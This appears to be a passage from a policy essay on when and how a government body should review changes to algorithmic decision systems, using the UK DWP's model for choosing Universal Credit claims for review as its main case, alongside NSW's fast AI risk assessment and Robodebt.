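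The choice of target could make a large difference. Suppose one claim has a 40% chance of containing a £200 error, and another has a 10% chance of containing a £4,000 error. A model trained to find incorrect claims picks the first. A model trained to find the most money in error picks the second, because its expected error is £400 instead of £80. Moving to the second target would raise savings, but more people with correct claims would be reviewed. If the model learns only from overpayments, it also is not trained to find people whom DWP pays too little.

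The number of DWP staff limits how many reviews it can do, much as the number of officers limits how many stops follow facial recognition, but the model could still pick the same people repeatedly. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol. DWP normally leaves at least six months between reviews, but it started a new review of her less than three months after finishing the last. It apologised, then restarted that review in March 2026. That review ended in May, and DWP began another in November, again too early. Her doctor had already warned the department that she was a suicide risk.

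There is no evidence that the AI model chose Jane's claim. But if a model gives a claim a high score in May because of facts that haven't changed by November, it will give the claim a high score again. DWP could program the six-month gap as a fixed rule that no score can override.

A parliamentary answer leaves open the question about new conclusions. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records that in October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, what proportion of the referrals staff had upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic, such as age, race or disability. The minister Lilian Greenwood gave no figures and replied that DWP does not use such models to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. Her answer does not rule out a model that selects claims for review, because an agent reviews those claims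 before any fraud investigation. But a score that marks someone's claim as probably wrong is still an inference about that person.

The nearest evidence on how errors are distributed comes from another DWP model. Since May 2022 it has flagged risky requests for advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first Universal Credit payment. DWP found it about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. The National Audit Office reported that the model also referred too many claimants aged 45 and over and too many foreign nationals, and that DWP had enough data to test only one of the nine protected characteristics. These results show that DWP may lack the data to check the new model for bias, but not that the new model is biased. In October 2025 the auditors listed a model in testing that was meant to help find and correct errors in Universal Credit claims.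 It may be the one DWP is now trying out.

Under the risk rules, an agent can preview a claim to check whether it meets the criteria. If the only criterion is a high score, every claim the model picks will meet it, and the agent will have no grounds for rejecting any at the preview. DWP could avoid this by giving agents a written list of other reasons to drop a claim, such as a recent review or a serious illness.

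Agents may also search harder for errors if they know that the model suspects a claim. DWP has dealt with this before. Foxglove, a legal campaign group, reports in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* that caseworkers using an earlier algorithm never saw the risk score and received a random mix of high- and low-risk cases. Foxglove had suspected the algorithm of targeting disabled people but found no evidence that it affected the outcome of reviews. Establishing this took three years, a delay DWP could have avoided by publishing the facts at the start.

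Contesting a review is difficult partly because the harm can begin when DWP selects the claim. A claimant can appeal against a decision that she owes money, but Jane had to use the complaints system to object to the reviews themselves. The Independent Case Examiner, which handles complaints that DWP has failed to resolve, upheld two of hers and recommended £100 compensation for the second. DWP then told her it would not review her again. If a model had selected her claim, she would also have needed to know that it had done so and which facts had raised her score.

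### How much to review

If the answer to all six questions is no, and the organisation has evidence for each answer, it can record equivalence, as it could for the pension formula. The record should name the baseline process, give its error rate and volume, and be signed by whoever accepted it.

If one answer is yes and the change doesn't affect the other five, the organisation can review only the changed part. For example, an agency that starts receiving employers' pay records from a new supplier could compare them with the previous supplier's records and leave the rest of the process as it is.

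If two or more answers are yes, the organisation should review the whole process, from how it selects people to how they appeal. Wrongful harm is calculated by multiplying several factors, so separate reviews can each accept a tolerable change and miss the combined effect. If one reviewer accepted five times as many cases and another accepted a tripling of the share of mistakes that go uncaught, the harm would be fifteen times as great. The European railway rule supports considering changes together, but no experiment supports a threshold of two. An organisation whose mistakes can cost people their homes might reasonably review everything after a single yes.

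DWP's model needs a review of the whole process because the selection rule has changed and the distribution of errors is unknown. Those two answers are enough, whatever the others are. DWP can continue the test, because a well-designed test would supply much of the evidence. It could choose 10,000 claims with the model, 10,000 with the risk rules and 10,000 at random, without telling agents how each claim was chosen. These 30,000 claims would equal about 3% of the reviews it carried out in 2024–25. With hit rates near 20%, DWP could measure the difference between two of the groups to within about one percentage point. The random group would also show what kinds of error both the model and the rules miss.

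### When to ask the questions again

The organisation should write down its review triggers when it makes the first decision. Expansion, a new model, a new use, and a run of successful appeals are worth including in almost every case.

The procedure should measure expansion from the volume at the last full review, so that a series of small increases can trigger a new one. If DWP had promised a new review each time the number of Targeted Case Reviews doubled, it would have had to carry out five new reviews between 2022–23 and 2024–25. That would have been a heavy burden, but DWP knew in 2022 that it wanted to expand quickly and could have asked for a review of the planned volume at the start.

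A new model can select different people even if its hit rate stays the same. The organisation can easily check this by running the old and new versions on the same claims. If each selects 100,000 claims but only 60,000 appear on both lists, the new version has selected 40,000 claims for review that the old one did not. The organisation should then find out who made those claims and whether the new version makes more mistakes about them.

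DWP may soon have to decide whether to put the model to a new use. PublicTechnology's *DWP to extend benefit error review regime* (2025) reported that the government had extended Targeted Case Reviews to 2031 and would start similar reviews of Pension Credit, which tops up the incomes of poorer pensioners. Using the model there would mean applying software tested on working-age people to people who are nearly all older. The advances model's problem with older claimants is a good reason to test the software again first.

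Some appeals will always succeed, so the organisation needs to set the number of successes that triggers another review. Suppose 10% of appeals normally succeed and the organisation examines them in batches of 50. It would expect about five successes per batch. Only about one batch in 40 would contain ten or more by chance, so ten is a sensible trigger. If a fault raised the success rate to 25%, a batch would reach the trigger about 84% of the time. The organisation should act sooner if a single appeal exposes a fault in the rule, since the same fault affects everyone else under that rule.

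Counting appeals misses people who never appeal, such as nearly all the Robodebt recipients whom the department invited to ask for a review. An organisation therefore also needs to recheck a random sample of decisions that nobody has challenged.

### Who should decide

The team that runs a system usually knows it best and should answer the six questions. It shouldn't decide alone what to do about the answers, because it often has a target that another review of the system could put at risk. DWP expected the reviews to save £2 billion by 2026–27 and later raised this to £13.6 billion by March 2030, according to the National Audit Office. A manager responsible for that figure has a strong reason to treat a new model as a minor improvement. Another official should make the decision, as the American privacy guidance requires, and should have the power to pause the system.

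Parliament can press a department to disclose more, but it works slowly and can't approve every update. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who examine government spending, concluded that DWP had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning, and DWP promised to publish an analysis of bias (Public Law Project, *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*). DWP first published detailed results for the advances model in July 2025, three years after it started using the model. A year later it sent the committee an assessment of how well the model worked (DWP, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). The committee's chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, said that government is "doomed to fail" with these tools if the public doesn't trust them (Trendall, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*,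 2026).

People whom a system affects should also take part, and an experiment in policing suggests how. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, brought together 15 people from the police, 11 community representatives and four academics for a day. Working in mixed groups, they discussed 13 police uses of AI, with particular attention to racial bias. They rated each use as low risk, as medium risk and acceptable only with rigorous checks, or as unacceptable. These are some of the ratings from the groups that completed a worksheet:

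| Use of AI | Low | Medium | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing public sentiment about the police | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Recruiting police staff | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Live facial recognition | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Transcribing or translating calls and interviews | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Advising whether to continue an investigation | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Predicting who will reoffend | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Participants seem to have been warier of tools that would take over a judgement about a person or a case. Three of the five groups rejected software that would advise whether to continue an investigation, which officers now decide, while four of the five saw little risk in software that summarises public opinion. But every group gave recruitment a medium rating, and recruiters also judge people. The uses also differ in how badly a mistake could hurt someone, so we can't tell from the ratings how much replacing a human process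 affected participants' views.

The participants were mostly people already working on racial bias in policing, so they don't represent the public or the police. All the groups also discussed the uses in the same order, which may have affected the later ratings. Jorgensen and colleagues report that participants objected to the premise of the tool for predicting reoffending more than to how it was built. This is the most useful result for a review, because an engineer who checks a model's accuracy is unlikely to raise that objection, and more accuracy wouldn't answer it. The groups were open to most of the uses, so they weren't simply rejecting technology.

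DWP could run a similar day with claimants, agents and welfare advisers. Jane could have told its designers that the timing of reviews matters as much as how it selects people.

### Delay, and a thirty-minute assessment

Reviewing a useful tool can keep it from people who would benefit. Suppose the model raised DWP's hit rate from 20% to 30%. The department could then find as many incorrect claims as it did in 2024–25 with about 616,000 reviews instead of 924,000. That would mean 308,000 fewer reviews of correct claims a year, or about 26,000 for each month the model was delayed. DWP might instead keep the number of reviews the same and look for more errors, which it has reason to do because of its savings target, but some people would probably still benefit.

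The Australian state of New South Wales has tried to make its AI risk assessments faster. The old ones were long and relied on officials' own judgement. The state's Office for AI told iTnews that a new spreadsheet cuts the time from days to less than 30 minutes (*NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*). Low-risk systems can move through quickly. The tool automatically classifies some others as high-risk, including public chatbots that collect sensitive personal information. These must go through privacy, security and legal reviews before an independent committee examines them.

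This is good evidence that delay is not a reason to skip the first look at a system. If an agency has 200 harmless tools and a full assessment of each takes three days, using the spreadsheet instead saves nearly 590 working days. However, the figure comes from the office that issued the tool, and it measures speed, not how often the tool gives a low rating to a system that deserves a high one.

A fast assessment is most likely to miss facts that the official filling it in doesn't know. She can quickly report that the system uses personal data, but she can't discover in half an hour that agents used to drop claims from people in hospital, or that a model makes most of its mistakes about people with irregular wages. She may also describe a model like DWP's as a tool that helps staff choose their work, which is accurate but makes it sound harmless.

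According to iTnews, existing systems in New South Wales apparently don't need reassessment unless their scope, risk or features have changed greatly. This rule has the same weakness as the GDPR's duty to review, because an agency may not know that the risk has changed until it reassesses the system.

The state could estimate how many of the spreadsheet's low-risk ratings are wrong by fully assessing a random sample of the systems that received them. Twenty full assessments would take 60 days, so the agency with 200 tools would still save most of the time needed to assess them all. If all twenty were harmless, up to one in seven of the rest could still have the wrong rating, but the state would know more than it does from timing the form.

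### Double standards and paperwork

Supporters of AI often complain that critics demand more of software than they demanded of people. DWP's reviews partly support this complaint. If its risk rules are no better than random selection, a flawed model could still be an improvement, and it would be unreasonable to reject the model for a bias that nobody has measured in the rules.

The procedure measures the old process first. DWP should publish the same measurements for the rules as for the model, including the share of correct claims that each selects from every group DWP can identify. If the model does better overall and treats no group much worse, DWP should use it, even though it will still make many mistakes. If the rules are biased, DWP should fix them whether or not it adopts the model. If reviews start only when the technology changes, a bad process can stay in place for years.

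The objection that assessments become paperwork is harder to answer. In its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP considered the statistical disparities alongside other factors, such as the scale of fraud and the safeguards in place, and concluded that it was reasonable and proportionate to continue. Yet in a letter to MPs, DWP put the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected. It argued that wider improvements in its controls had prevented much more fraud indirectly. A sceptic could fairly ask what result would have led DWP to stop using the model.

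An organisation can answer that question before it has any results. DWP could state, for instance, that it will suspend the new model if the share of correct claims it selects is more than a fifth higher for one age group than for another. Officials could still argue for an exception afterwards, but they would have to do so openly. Publishing an assessment also gives it some value even when the department ignores the findings. Auditors and campaigners were able to criticise the advances model's treatment of older people because DWP had released the figures.

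### Reviewing before launch or after it

In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), the Australian welfare law scholar Terry Carney examines whether Australia's reforms could cope with another failure like Robodebt. He concludes that they have restored ways for individuals to correct mistakes but neglect harm that a system does to many people at once. He also thinks preventive measures before launch are poorly suited to mass decisions in human services, and that frameworks based on rating risk rest on a misreading of welfare. He notes that tribunals, courts and protections before launch have all failed against similar systems in other countries.

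The arithmetic of mass decisions supports him. Suppose a system always makes an error when a claimant is in a situation that affects one in 1,000. A test on 10,000 claims would include about ten such errors, which could easily go unnoticed in the overall error rate. Across 924,000 reviews, there would be about 920. Political pressure can also undermine an early review. When a government has already announced the savings, as Australia's had with Robodebt, officials have little reason to report that the plan won't work.

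These are good reasons to put more effort into what happens after launch, but not to drop the advance review. Once DWP has switched off its risk rules and its agents have got used to the model's choices, it can no longer measure the process it replaced. The advance review can be fairly short, provided it records that baseline and makes sure the department can reverse the change. For as long as DWP uses the model, it should also select a random share of claims without it. A successful appeal doesn't help the next person the model selects, so somebody outside the department should see the results from the random share and have the power to suspend the model for everyone.
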